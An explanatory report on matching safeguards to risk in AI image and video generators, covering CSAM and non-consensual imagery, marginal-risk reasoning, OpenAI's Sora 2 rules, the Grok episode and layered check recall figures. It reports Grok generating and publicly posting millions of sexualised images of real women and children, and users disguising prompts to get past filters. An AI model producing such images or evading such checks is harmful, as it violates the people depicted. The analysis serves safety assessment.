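# Matching safeguards to risk in AI image and video generators

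## What can go wrong with an image or video generator, and what makes a safeguard proportionate?

An AI image or video generator is a program that turns a written description (a prompt) into a new picture or clip. Many generators can also alter a photo as the prompt directs. They are available as a feature of a chatbot such as ChatGPT, as a social app, as a programming interface that other companies build on, or as a file to download and run at home. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week for that company's tools alone.

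Some people try to use image and video generators to cause harm, for example by making a fake nude of a classmate or a forged video of a politician. Developers build safeguards against this misuse, but every safeguard also blocks some harmless requests and takes money and time to run. A safeguard is proportionate when its strength and drawbacks fit the likelihood, severity and scale of the harm in the setting where people use the model. How a generator makes a picture determines which safeguards are possible.

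### From prompt to picture

Most generators use a method called diffusion. AI Engineer's *Building Image and Video Generators from Latents to Control* (2026), a write-up of a talk by the Google DeepMind researcher Sander Dieleman, describes the steps. The developer first trains a compressor, which shrinks each training image to a small grid of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the grid back into pixels. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels might become a grid of 32 by 32. The developer then adds random noise to the compressed images and trains a second network to predict the clean image.

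To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses this second network to predict the picture underneath. The first prediction is blurry because many different pictures could fit the same noise, so the program moves only a small step towards it and predicts again. Broad shapes settle first and fine detail last. The decoder then produces the visible image. Most modern video generators apply the same process to all the frames of a clip at once.

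The prompt steers every step. The network makes one prediction without the prompt, $u$, and one with it, $c$, and the program uses

$$u + s(c - u)$$

where a scale $s$ above 1 exaggerates whatever the prompt contributes. An uploaded photo can serve as a further steering signal, and it specifies a person's face far more exactly than words can.

Some newer image generators, such as the one OpenAI (2025) built into its GPT-4o model, are autoregressive, meaning that they produce a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces text. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, found that generators built on language models follow complicated prompts better than diffusion models do, and partly for that reason produce more unsafe images.

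Neither method distinguishes permitted pictures from forbidden ones by default, so a developer who wants that distinction has to add it.

### Where a developer can intervene

Developers can first apply safeguards to the training data. OpenAI searches its data for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and removes it, so that the model does not develop the ability to produce more. Removal alone cannot guarantee this, because a model can combine things it saw only separately in training, an ability called concept fusion. To demonstrate this with a harmless example, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained diffusion models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, but none showing both. The models could then draw blonde people in glasses. A model that has seen ordinary photos of children and adult pornography might combine those too. Thorn and All Tech Is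 Human's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a guide that the two nonprofits wrote with several AI companies, therefore advises developers of downloadable models to keep children and adult sexual content out of the same training set.

The developer can also train the model further so that it rejects certain prompts. The remaining safeguards operate outside the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report on one of the company's 2026 image models, describes a typical arrangement. In the first prompt check, a language model screens each request before it reaches the image generator. In the second, another model examines the text and any uploaded image together, because a harmless photo and a mild-sounding instruction can combine into a malicious edit. The same model then performs an output check, inspecting the finished picture before the user sees it. Developers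 have more to inspect with video, and for its Sora 2 video generator OpenAI lists prompts, frames, audio transcripts and users' comments.

A provider has two more opportunities to act after an image is generated. It can suspend an account that shows a pattern of misuse, because someone whose first attempt fails may keep trying. It can also mark the published file, as OpenAI does by attaching a record of origin to each image and embedding an invisible watermark. These marks do not prevent harmful images, but they can help other people recognise them as artificial.

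Where a model runs affects how many of these measures its developer can rely on, so two models with identical abilities can carry quite different risks. A hosted model runs on the provider's own computers, so the provider can check every request and output. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Its developer can still clean the training data and train the model to refuse. But a user with a private copy can delete the checks around the model, retrain it, and leave off the watermark, and the developer has no account to suspend. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can publish a hosted model's parameters at any time but cannot take them back once it has.

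### The main harms

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the most serious harm from image and video generators. Thorn and All Tech Is Human define it as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. The definition also covers lewd images and images that focus on the genitals, even if the child is not engaging in a sexual act. AI-generated CSAM includes wholly artificial pictures and real photos with generated elements added.

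Kale and colleagues describe several ways in which AI-generated sexual abuse material harms children. Offenders retrain models on existing abuse images to make new ones of the same victims. They also turn innocent photos into sexual ones and use them for blackmail. The volume of artificial images makes it harder for the police to find children who are being abused now. According to the same paper, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation received more than 440,000 reports about AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023 and 2024. The number of reports depends on how hard companies look as well as how much offenders make, so surveys are probably a better guide to how many people are affected. In one survey cited in the paper, 1 in 17 American teenagers said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

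Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Much of it comes from nudifiers, services that turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude. The practice is older than today's generators. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces it back to Photoshop and mentions a bot on a messaging app that had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Victims suffer psychological harm, and some face extortion.

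People can also use a generator to deceive others by imitating a real person's likeness, meaning their recognisable face, body or voice. Fraud and political forgery both depend on the result looking real, which it now does. *How does AI video generation work?* (Retta, 2026) reports a study by Runway, a maker of video generators, in which over 90% of participants could not reliably tell its five-second clips from real footage. Runway has an interest in that result, but OpenAI also names more convincing deepfakes as the new risk of its Images 2.5 model.

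Violent and hateful pictures are a broader group, ranging from gore to extremist propaganda, and their harm depends heavily on how people use them. For example, a picture of a bloody battlefield may be appropriate in a history lesson but may be a threat when someone sends it to a refugee.

The least obvious harm comes from dangerous instructions. A generator that can draw accurate labelled diagrams could in principle give instructions in an image that a chatbot would refuse to give in text. OpenAI tested this by giving two of its image models questions from its biology and cybersecurity evaluations, telling them to write the answers inside the image, and grading those answers. Neither model reached the capability level that OpenAI classes as "High", but the company applied the biological safeguards for that level as a precaution.

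Sexual content includes three categories that people often treat as one. CSAM is defined by the age of the person shown, and NCII by identity and consent. Lawful adult content is sexual imagery of fictional or consenting adults that is legal where it is made. CSAM and NCII can overlap, as when a pupil uses a nudifier on a photo of a 15-year-old classmate. NCII and lawful adult content can look exactly alike, because a nude of an adult woman may show a fictional person, a real woman who requested the image herself, or a real woman who never consented, which is a serious violation. An output check that looks only for nudity cannot tell these cases apart, so the provider needs other evidence, such as whether the user uploaded a photo of a real person or named one.

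### Weighing harm against cost

For most harms the reasoning about safeguards is ordinary cost and benefit. Expected harm is likelihood times severity times scale:

$$H = p \times s \times n$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a given request leads to harm, $s$ is how bad the harm is, and $n$ is the number of requests. A safeguard is proportionate when the part of $H$ it prevents outweighs the lawful use it blocks and its other burdens, such as computing, delay, staff, and the loss of privacy when a company inspects people's requests.

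Two measures describe how well a check does this. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that it catches, and over-refusal is how often it blocks requests or outputs that break no rule. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one request in 100,000 breaks the rules. At 4 billion images a week, that makes 40,000 violations. A check with 95% recall stops 38,000 of them and misses 2,000. If it also wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000, it blocks about 4 million harmless pictures a week, or roughly 105 for each violation that it stops. Many people would accept that level of over-refusal to stop fake nudes of real people, but it is too high if the violations are crude jokes.

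Severity can therefore justify a check on something very rare, which is the logic of OpenAI's precaution about biology. Doubling the number of users doubles both the violations stopped and the harmless requests blocked, so size alone doesn't justify a blunter check. A big provider does have more reason to develop a better check, because the development cost is largely fixed and can be spread over more requests. These comparisons are inexact because there is no common unit for measuring a teenager's humiliation against the inconvenience of a blocked birthday card. The formula is mostly useful for identifying which quantity two people disagree about.

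One correction to the sum matters a great deal. If a person can make the same picture just as easily elsewhere, then refusing the request prevents little. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it in the case of open-weight models:

1. Name the threat and the people behind it.
2. Describe the risk that exists already.
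3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper applies the steps to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Photoshop and face-swapping tools already existed, and websites already had ways to take images down. But users could retrain open-weight models to depict a specific person, and once someone shared the retrained model, people with no skill could use it. Defence looked hard because the models run on a phone or laptop and nobody can recall them, although action against the specially adapted versions was feasible. The paper concludes that the marginal risk was considerable. By the same steps, it judges the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. The method's main merit is that it distinguishes these two cases, which a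 general argument about the dangers of openness would have treated alike.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, and it covers only dangers that someone has already thought of. The choice of baseline is another difficulty. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) also uses the term "marginal risks", here for the new risks that came with abilities OpenAI's earlier DALL·E 3 image models lacked. Comparing a release with earlier models is a sensible way to find out what needs new work, but if every developer compares each release only with the one before, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no single assessment records.

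### Limits that are not for sale

Some safeguards come from weighing benefits against harms, while others are absolute limits that apply regardless of the benefits. A hardware shop that sells kitchen knives uses both. It may check the ages of young customers, but it does not investigate every buyer, because the trouble would far exceed the benefit. If a customer says whom he plans to stab, however, the shop refuses to sell him a knife, however much he offers to pay.

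Tse and colleagues use the term "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes of this sort, in areas such as biological threats and cyberattacks. For image and video generators, the main candidates are CSAM, which is illegal in most countries, and NCII. A developer that treats these as absolute limits does not consider how much customers would benefit from such material, or whether the marginal risk is low because a competitor already supplies it.

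Even under an absolute limit, every check misses something, and a provider that wanted complete certainty would have to close the service. An absolute limit rules out permitting the forbidden images on purpose, or leaving a known route to them open because closing it would cost money. The developer still faces a trade-off in deciding how much lawful material to block as a safety margin. A check strict enough to stop nearly every sexual image of a 17-year-old will also stop many images of adults who look young, and on a service that allows adult content the developer has to decide how many of those to block.

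## Which features of a deployment raise or lower the risk?

A developer can affect the likelihood, severity and scale of harm without changing the model, by deciding what people may upload, who may use the tool and who sees the results. Most of the evidence comes from two products. OpenAI launched its Sora video app in 2025 with strict rules about depicting real people. A few months later Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted large numbers of sexualised images on the social network X.

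### The features one by one

Photorealism mostly raises the severity of harm. A cartoon of a politician taking a bribe is satire, while a realistic photo of the same scene can pass as evidence. With intimate images, photorealism also raises the likelihood of harm, because a blackmailer has little use for a picture in which nobody recognises the victim. Resemblance to a particular person's face is what matters in these cases. xAI's new image model improved this in July 2025 by keeping a person's face closer to the original photo while changing the rest, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report on Grok under Canada's privacy law. For dangerous instructions, realism hardly matters, since a crude diagram can be accurate.

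Letting users edit uploaded photos makes harm to private individuals more likely. A text prompt may be enough to depict a celebrity who appears often in the training data, but a user normally needs a photo to depict a classmate. Once a tool accepts photos, anyone whose picture is online is a possible target, and the user needs no skill. Most edits are harmless, though, so a ban on uploads would mostly block harmless uses.

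Video and sound can make harm more severe, because a clip of someone apparently speaking in their own voice is harder to dismiss than a still picture. They are also harder to check, because one frame among hundreds may be sexual, or the soundtrack of innocent footage may contain a threat. Abilities can also be more dangerous in combination. Potapov, in *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, an article for the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation, gives the example of a company that adds voice cloning to a text generator, which allows a kind of impersonation that neither tool could support alone.

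The form of access determines how much misuse a developer can see and stop. A programming interface gives a provider less oversight than its own app but more than a download, because the provider sees the requests but may know little about the people making them, who are another company's customers. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) states that the company also scans for CSAM on its programming interface, unless a customer meets strict criteria for an exemption. The scale of harm from a downloadable model depends on how often people copy the file. Potapov describes people who retrain such models and sell them as dedicated abuse generators.

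Allowing young users raises the risk because they may see unsuitable pictures and may also make them of each other. An adults-only rule reduces both risks, but Potapov warns companies not to assume that it solves child safety. Children borrow accounts and get past age checks, and adults can still generate CSAM.

Anonymity probably makes misuse more likely, since people who expect no consequences take more risks, and it makes suspensions easy to evade. xAI relied on this reasoning in its privacy assessment. It limited requests from people who weren't logged in, so that a persistent abuser would need an account the company could ban. Accounts also help after the fact. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that the company sued a man in July over images of adults and children. But much of the abuse on X came from people who had accounts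 and made their requests in public, so accounts alone are a weak deterrent.

Immediate public posting raises both the severity and the scale of abuse. Strangers and acquaintances can see the picture before the victim knows it exists, and each picture gives other users the idea of requesting one. A private output spreads only if someone decides to share it. One benefit of public posting is that outsiders can count the abuse. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable method of counting harmful deepfakes from its separate app, so all estimates of Grok's output below cover only what appeared on X.

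### How OpenAI varied its rules for Sora 2

In September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which could produce realistic video with matching sound, through an app with a public feed. The release had most of the features that raise risk. In response, OpenAI admitted the first users by invitation, accepted no uploaded videos at launch, and restricted uploads of images containing a photorealistic person.

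Sora blocked videos of real people, including public figures, unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, which let them control the use of their likeness. OpenAI still applied extra checks to cameo videos for nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud. This is sensible, because someone who agrees to appear in a friend's video has not agreed to appear in every kind of video.

OpenAI also distinguished between young users and young people in images. It applied stricter thresholds to accounts it believed belonged to under-18s. If its software detected a possible minor in an uploaded image, OpenAI tightened the rules for everything made from that image, whoever the user was. The public feed had to suit teenagers regardless of who was watching, so a video could be allowed in an adult's private library but not in the feed.

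These rules blocked many harmless uses, such as animating a portrait of one's late grandfather. It is hard to say whether the rules' benefits in practice justified blocking them, because the error rates OpenAI published at launch came from test prompts and the app did not last long. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company closed the app and website on 26 April 2026 and scheduled the end of the programming interface for 24 September. The reasons were commercial, so the closure is no evidence for or against the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a lot of computing power when the company wanted to focus on business products. Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT.

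### What Grok's image tool allowed

People could use Grok in three ways. X Corp., which runs the social network X, offered it there as a private chatbot. xAI ran a separate app and website. xAI also ran @Grok, an X account that users could address in any public thread and that replied there. Pictures from @Grok were public by default. In the other two versions, other people could see a picture only if the user shared a link.

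xAI expanded the public version in stages. In March 2025 it let @Grok generate images from text, and about a month later it added the editing of photos. The model with better facial likeness followed in July. On 23 and 24 December X gained an "Edit Image" button that worked on any picture, including other people's. The button sent the user to Grok's website, from which they could post the result back to X.

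xAI had never separately assessed the privacy risks of the @Grok account, arguing that it was only another route to abilities Grok already had. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected this argument because a picture posted in a public thread affects the person shown differently from one in a private chat. In its general assessment, xAI mentioned sexual exploitation but rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a low risk and did not consider that many users might make them at once.

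On 31 December, Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about fourteen times as many. Many users were asking it to undress women and children in real photos. @Grok had been able to edit photos since the spring, so the model's ability cannot explain the jump. Publicity and imitation are more likely causes, and both depended on requests and results being visible to everyone.

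### How many images?

Each estimate is based on a sample and uses its own definition of a sexualised image. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them (65%) counted as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. This estimate is higher than the newspaper's partly because it includes men and children. It also includes people in swimwear or underwear, and the nonprofit did not assess whether they had consented,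 according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some of the 3 million images may therefore have been users' jokes about themselves.

The same sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to roughly 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates the finding as at least 23,000 CSAM images, because the number is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and a picture of a child in swimwear may fall outside the definition of CSAM.

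Two smaller studies support the same conclusion. The nonprofit AI Forensics examined about 20,000 images from the week up to 1 January and found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire". Of those, 81% showed women, according to Computer Weekly. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh monitored @Grok for 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour.

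The scale of the output from xAI's Grok suggests that it added significantly to the risk, even though nudifiers already existed. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexualised deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Grok posted more than forty times as many sexualised images in nine days, though the comparison is rough because a video takes more effort than an edited photo. Other tools could make the same pictures, but Grok made them free, effortless and public on a major social network.

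### xAI's restrictions

The companies told the Canadian commissioner that they had started searching for violating images on 28 December, the day on which @Grok posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two young girls. The main restrictions came later:

- On 8 January xAI limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers and, by its own account, blocked sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people there.
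- On 14 January it extended the block to the chatbot inside X and to the separate app. X also announced that @Grok would no longer show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.
- By June it had closed the app's main image tool to non-paying users, improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing, and begun testing a check that considers the context of a prompt.

These measures clearly reduced the problem. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from over half to nearly 10% by mid-January. It is less clear how much abuse remained, because X Corp. reported in March that violations had fallen by about half but, as the commissioner pointed out, did not give the starting figure. The payment rule reduced the number of users without changing what a subscriber could request.

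Reporters also found gaps. Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January that people could still make sexual images privately in the app, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions reports that the app still undressed real people. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that it had covered the app on 14 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still available on Grok's platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok sexualised pictures of people even when the user said those people had not consented.

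xAI attributes the episode to determined abusers. It told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had disguised their requests with innocent-sounding words. In November the company, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, repeated that people had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and said that it had acted promptly, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. Some users no doubt did this. But Conger and colleagues describe many who simply asked for clothes to be removed, and disguised wording should not defeat an output check. xAI said that it had filters on both prompts and outputs. It may have had too few people to maintain them: Vergnolle cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

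Musk wrote on 14 January that, with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow topless images of imaginary adults but not of real ones (post reproduced in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, Popular AI, 2026). The rule is coherent, but it works only if the software can tell who is real. An uploaded photo is the best available clue that someone is real, so the failures with uploaded photos are hard to excuse.

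### What regulators and courts have done

Canada's investigation ended in June 2026, when the privacy commissioner found that X Corp. and xAI had broken the law by using people's images for sexualised deepfakes without valid consent and for a purpose that no reasonable person would consider appropriate. The companies replied that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate, but the commissioner answered that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. He recommended that they suspend it until they could prove that their safeguards worked. They refused, and he has no power to force them (BC FIPA, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). They did agree to annual independent audits and regular monitoring.

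Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, had narrowed to illegal content and had produced no findings. Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The case covers only part of Grok. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because the law applies to content that users share with each other. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened its own inquiry into both companies that month.

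The European Commission has been investigating since 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December. The EU also banned nudifiers, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* links the ban to the outrage over Grok. Several other countries blocked the chatbot, some temporarily, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026, accusing the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also claims that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice. No court has ruled on these claims. Women depicted in Grok's deepfakes have brought a proposed class action in California, where a federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. xAI also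 went to court to stop a Minnesota law against nudification tools that took effect in August. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that a judge declined to block the law in September and noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images.

### Frameworks that tie safeguards to the release

Several published frameworks could have helped xAI anticipate the problem. One item on the Tech Coalition's checklist, which Potapov presents, is whether a company assesses each new capability for misuse before it ships or only after the first incident. Assessing each one before release would have required xAI to review @Grok when it gained image generation, when it gained editing, when the likeness improved, and when the button appeared. Other items are whether the company scans uploads as well as outputs, and whether its tests cover CSAM that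 no database yet contains.

The Canadian commissioner applied a four-part test: how sensitive the information is, whether the company has a legitimate need, whether a less invasive method would achieve the same result at comparable cost, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefit. This is similar to weighing harm against cost, as described earlier. The commissioner accepted that photo editing was a legitimate product and concluded that xAI could have kept nearly all of the product's value while building strong safeguards before launch.

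Other frameworks start from how a model is released. For example, the guide by Thorn and All Tech Is Human has stricter advice on training data for downloadable models.

All of them leave the hardest decisions to judgement. The checklist sets no minimum recall or acceptable number of failures, and xAI could truthfully have answered that it filtered both prompts and outputs. The commissioner wanted proof that the safeguards were "sufficient" but gave no figure. Companies can also choose what they assess. EU law requires the largest platforms to report on their services' risks each year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

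### An illustrative example: one model, four deployments

Suppose a developer has one photorealistic image model and is considering four ways to offer it. The developer has already removed CSAM from the training data and prohibits CSAM and NCII without exception. The table shows which further safeguards make sense.

| Safeguard | In-house design tool, no uploads | Consumer chatbot that edits photos | Tool that replies publicly on a social network | Download |
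|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output checks | Yes | Yes | Yes, before posting | Users can remove them |
| Check on uploaded photos | Unnecessary | Yes | Yes | Users can remove it |
| Opt-in before anyone edits a person's photo | Unnecessary | Only for risky edits | Yes | Unenforceable |
| Stricter rules for under-18s | Unnecessary | For young users | For every post | Unenforceable |
| Limit on sudden surges | Unnecessary | Useful | Yes | Impossible |
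| Tests of retrained versions | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Yes, before release |

The design tool serves 50 employees of a furniture company. If each makes 40 pictures a day for 250 working days, they produce 500,000 a year, about as many as @Grok posted in one day at its peak. The employer knows every user by name, and nobody can upload a photo of a colleague. Ordinary checks for sexual content and for the names of real people are enough. Age estimates and a moderation team for user complaints would add cost but prevent almost no harm.

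The chatbot has millions of users, many of whom want to edit family photos. Requiring written consent from everyone in a holiday photo would make the feature useless. The developer can instead let people brighten a face or replace a background, refuse to undress or sexualise anyone in an uploaded photo, and apply tighter thresholds if the person looks young. The developer also needs to suspend users who repeatedly request prohibited edits. Because the results are private, the chatbot does not need the all-ages standard of a public feed.

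The developer of the public reply tool has to reduce the number of attempts to make harmful images, as well as improve its checks. If a check had stopped 95% of the 1.8 million sexualised images of women that @Grok posted in nine days, it would still have let 90,000 through, each immediately visible to strangers. Reducing attempts means refusing to edit photos of people who have not opted in, capping sudden surges, and having a switch that pauses all image replies while staff investigate. If every post already suits teenagers, the tool does not need to estimate each viewer's age, and it does not need to restrict landscapes, cartoons or product pictures.

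A developer that releases a model for download has to make all its decisions before release. It should test what the model can do after someone has removed the filter and retrained it. If the retrained model is a good nudifier, the developer can withhold the photo-editing version and publish a weaker one, or offer the model only as a hosted service.

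## What do the checks around a hosted model catch?

The provider of a hosted model can inspect every request and every picture, but few providers reveal how much their checks catch. OpenAI has published more figures than Google or Stability AI. Its April *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports how many violating images each check caught or missed. Its September report on Images 2.5 gives results for each type of harm.

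### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a neighbour and asks ChatGPT for a realistic press photo of him in handcuffs outside a courthouse. OpenAI says its safeguards should stop fabricated and compromising pictures of real people.

A language model checks whether a request breaks the rules before the image generator receives it. Refusing at this stage saves the computation needed to make a picture, and the wording can reveal a purpose that the picture would not show. If the user adds that he wants the neighbour to lose his job, that remark is enough to justify refusing. Without it, the request looks innocent, because an actor might want the same picture of himself.

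Next, a safety model that can read both text and images examines the photo and the instruction together. The man in the photo is probably real, and the instruction would show him as a criminal suspect. But the photo doesn't establish whether he is the user. This check also runs before the generator has drawn anything, so it has to predict the result.

The same safety model then inspects the finished picture. This is the first point at which a check can catch something the generator added unprompted, such as a news channel's logo or a caption naming a crime. But the picture alone contains little evidence about consent or purpose.

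Account review looks at a user's activity over time. One courthouse picture is weak evidence of harassment, but ten pictures of the same man in different disgraceful situations are strong evidence. The user may already have the first picture by the time a review finds the pattern. OpenAI describes account review in most detail for biological misuse, where AI models and human reviewers look for patterns and the company suspends some accounts.

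If the picture gets through, provenance marks may still limit the damage. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes two. One is a signed record attached to the file in C2PA, a format several companies developed together. It can show who issued the picture and how it was made or edited, but a screenshot or a change of file format can remove it. The other is SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind embedded in the pixels. It survives more of these changes but carries less information.

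The neighbour's employer could upload the picture to OpenAI's public checking tool. If the tool finds a mark, the picture almost certainly came from OpenAI's software. If it finds nothing, the employer learns very little. OpenAI's *Content provenance* explains that the marks may have been lost or damaged, that the picture may predate them, or that another company's model may have made it.

Marks also help only when the harm depends on someone believing the picture is real. A fake picture of someone in handcuffs does much less harm once their employer knows it is fake, but a fake nude can humiliate its victim even with a label.

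### How the checks for Images 2.0 overlapped

OpenAI tested the checks with 3,112 prompts intended to produce forbidden images. It generated a picture for each prompt and recorded what each check would have caught on its own. An AI grader judged every picture ten times, and by consensus of those judgments, 685 pictures (22.0%) broke the rules.

The output check caught 598 of the 685, a recall of 87.3%. The prompt check caught 529, or 77.2%. Together they caught 658. Since 598 and 529 add up to 1,127, which is 469 more than 658, both checks must have caught the same 469 pictures. The rest of the breakdown follows:

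| | Prompt check caught it | Prompt check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output check caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Output check missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The prompt check has the lower recall, but it is worth having because without it, 87 violating pictures would have reached users instead of 27.

If the two checks failed independently, the expected number of pictures that both miss would be

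$$685 \times \frac{87}{685} \times \frac{156}{685} \approx 20$$

The actual number was 27, so their failures seem to coincide to some extent, though the excess is only seven pictures and chance could explain much of it. Some overlap is still plausible because one company built both checks around the same policies, and a vaguely worded rule could cause both to miss the same picture. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a third check with 80% recall would catch 80% of the pictures that the first two miss.

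The grader may also make errors. If it misses the same kinds of violations as the checks, some violating pictures got past all three and are not counted among the 27.

The 27 failures amount to 0.87% of all the prompts. It would be a mistake to apply that rate to the billions of pictures that ordinary users make each week, because OpenAI wrote these prompts to cause trouble. The rate is more relevant to someone who is trying to break the rules, and that person can try again. If every attempt had an independent 0.87% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

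$$1 - (1 - 0.0087)^{100} \approx 58\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, and some requests will fail every time. Still, the calculation shows why a provider needs account review even when its other checks have a combined recall of 96.1%.

OpenAI does not report how many of the 2,427 acceptable pictures the checks would have blocked. A check that blocked everything would have perfect recall, so these results cannot show whether the safeguards are proportionate.

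### Lower recall, similar protection

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons about a request and can search the web before generating an image. This mode produced so few violating pictures that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect enough. Of 6,944 pictures, 464 broke the rules. The two checks together caught 406 of these and missed 58, a recall of 87.5%.

Judged by recall alone, thinking mode looks much less safe than the standard mode. But the share of prompts that end in an unsafe picture depends on two things, namely how often the model draws a violating picture and how often the checks miss it:

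| | Violating pictures | Missed by both checks | Unsafe pictures among all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mode | 22.0% | 3.9% | 0.87% |
| Thinking mode | 6.7% | 12.5% | 0.84% |

The final shares are almost the same. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into an acceptable picture. A request for a gory battlefield might produce a battlefield without the gore.

This training may also explain the lower recall. If the model now handles blatant requests safely, the violating pictures that remain are mostly subtle ones. The checks would then be no worse in thinking mode, but would have harder pictures to catch. Alternatively, the model may add objectionable details the user never mentioned when it researches and elaborates a prompt. Both explanations fit the larger drop in recall for the prompt check (from 77.2% to 47.8%) than for the output check (from 87.3% to 76.9%).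 OpenAI's figures don't show which is right.

### Results by category for Images 2.5

OpenAI sorted its test results for Images 2.5 into three outcomes: the user gets a safe picture, the checks block the request or the picture, or an unsafe picture gets through. The release includes two models, Sunburst and Flare. The table gives Sunburst's results, and its last column gives the unsafe share for Images 2.0 on the same test.

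| Type of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
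| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |

The checks blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts, compared with 9.2% of political prompts. OpenAI may well block sexual content at a lower level of certainty than political content, but these figures do not prove that it does.

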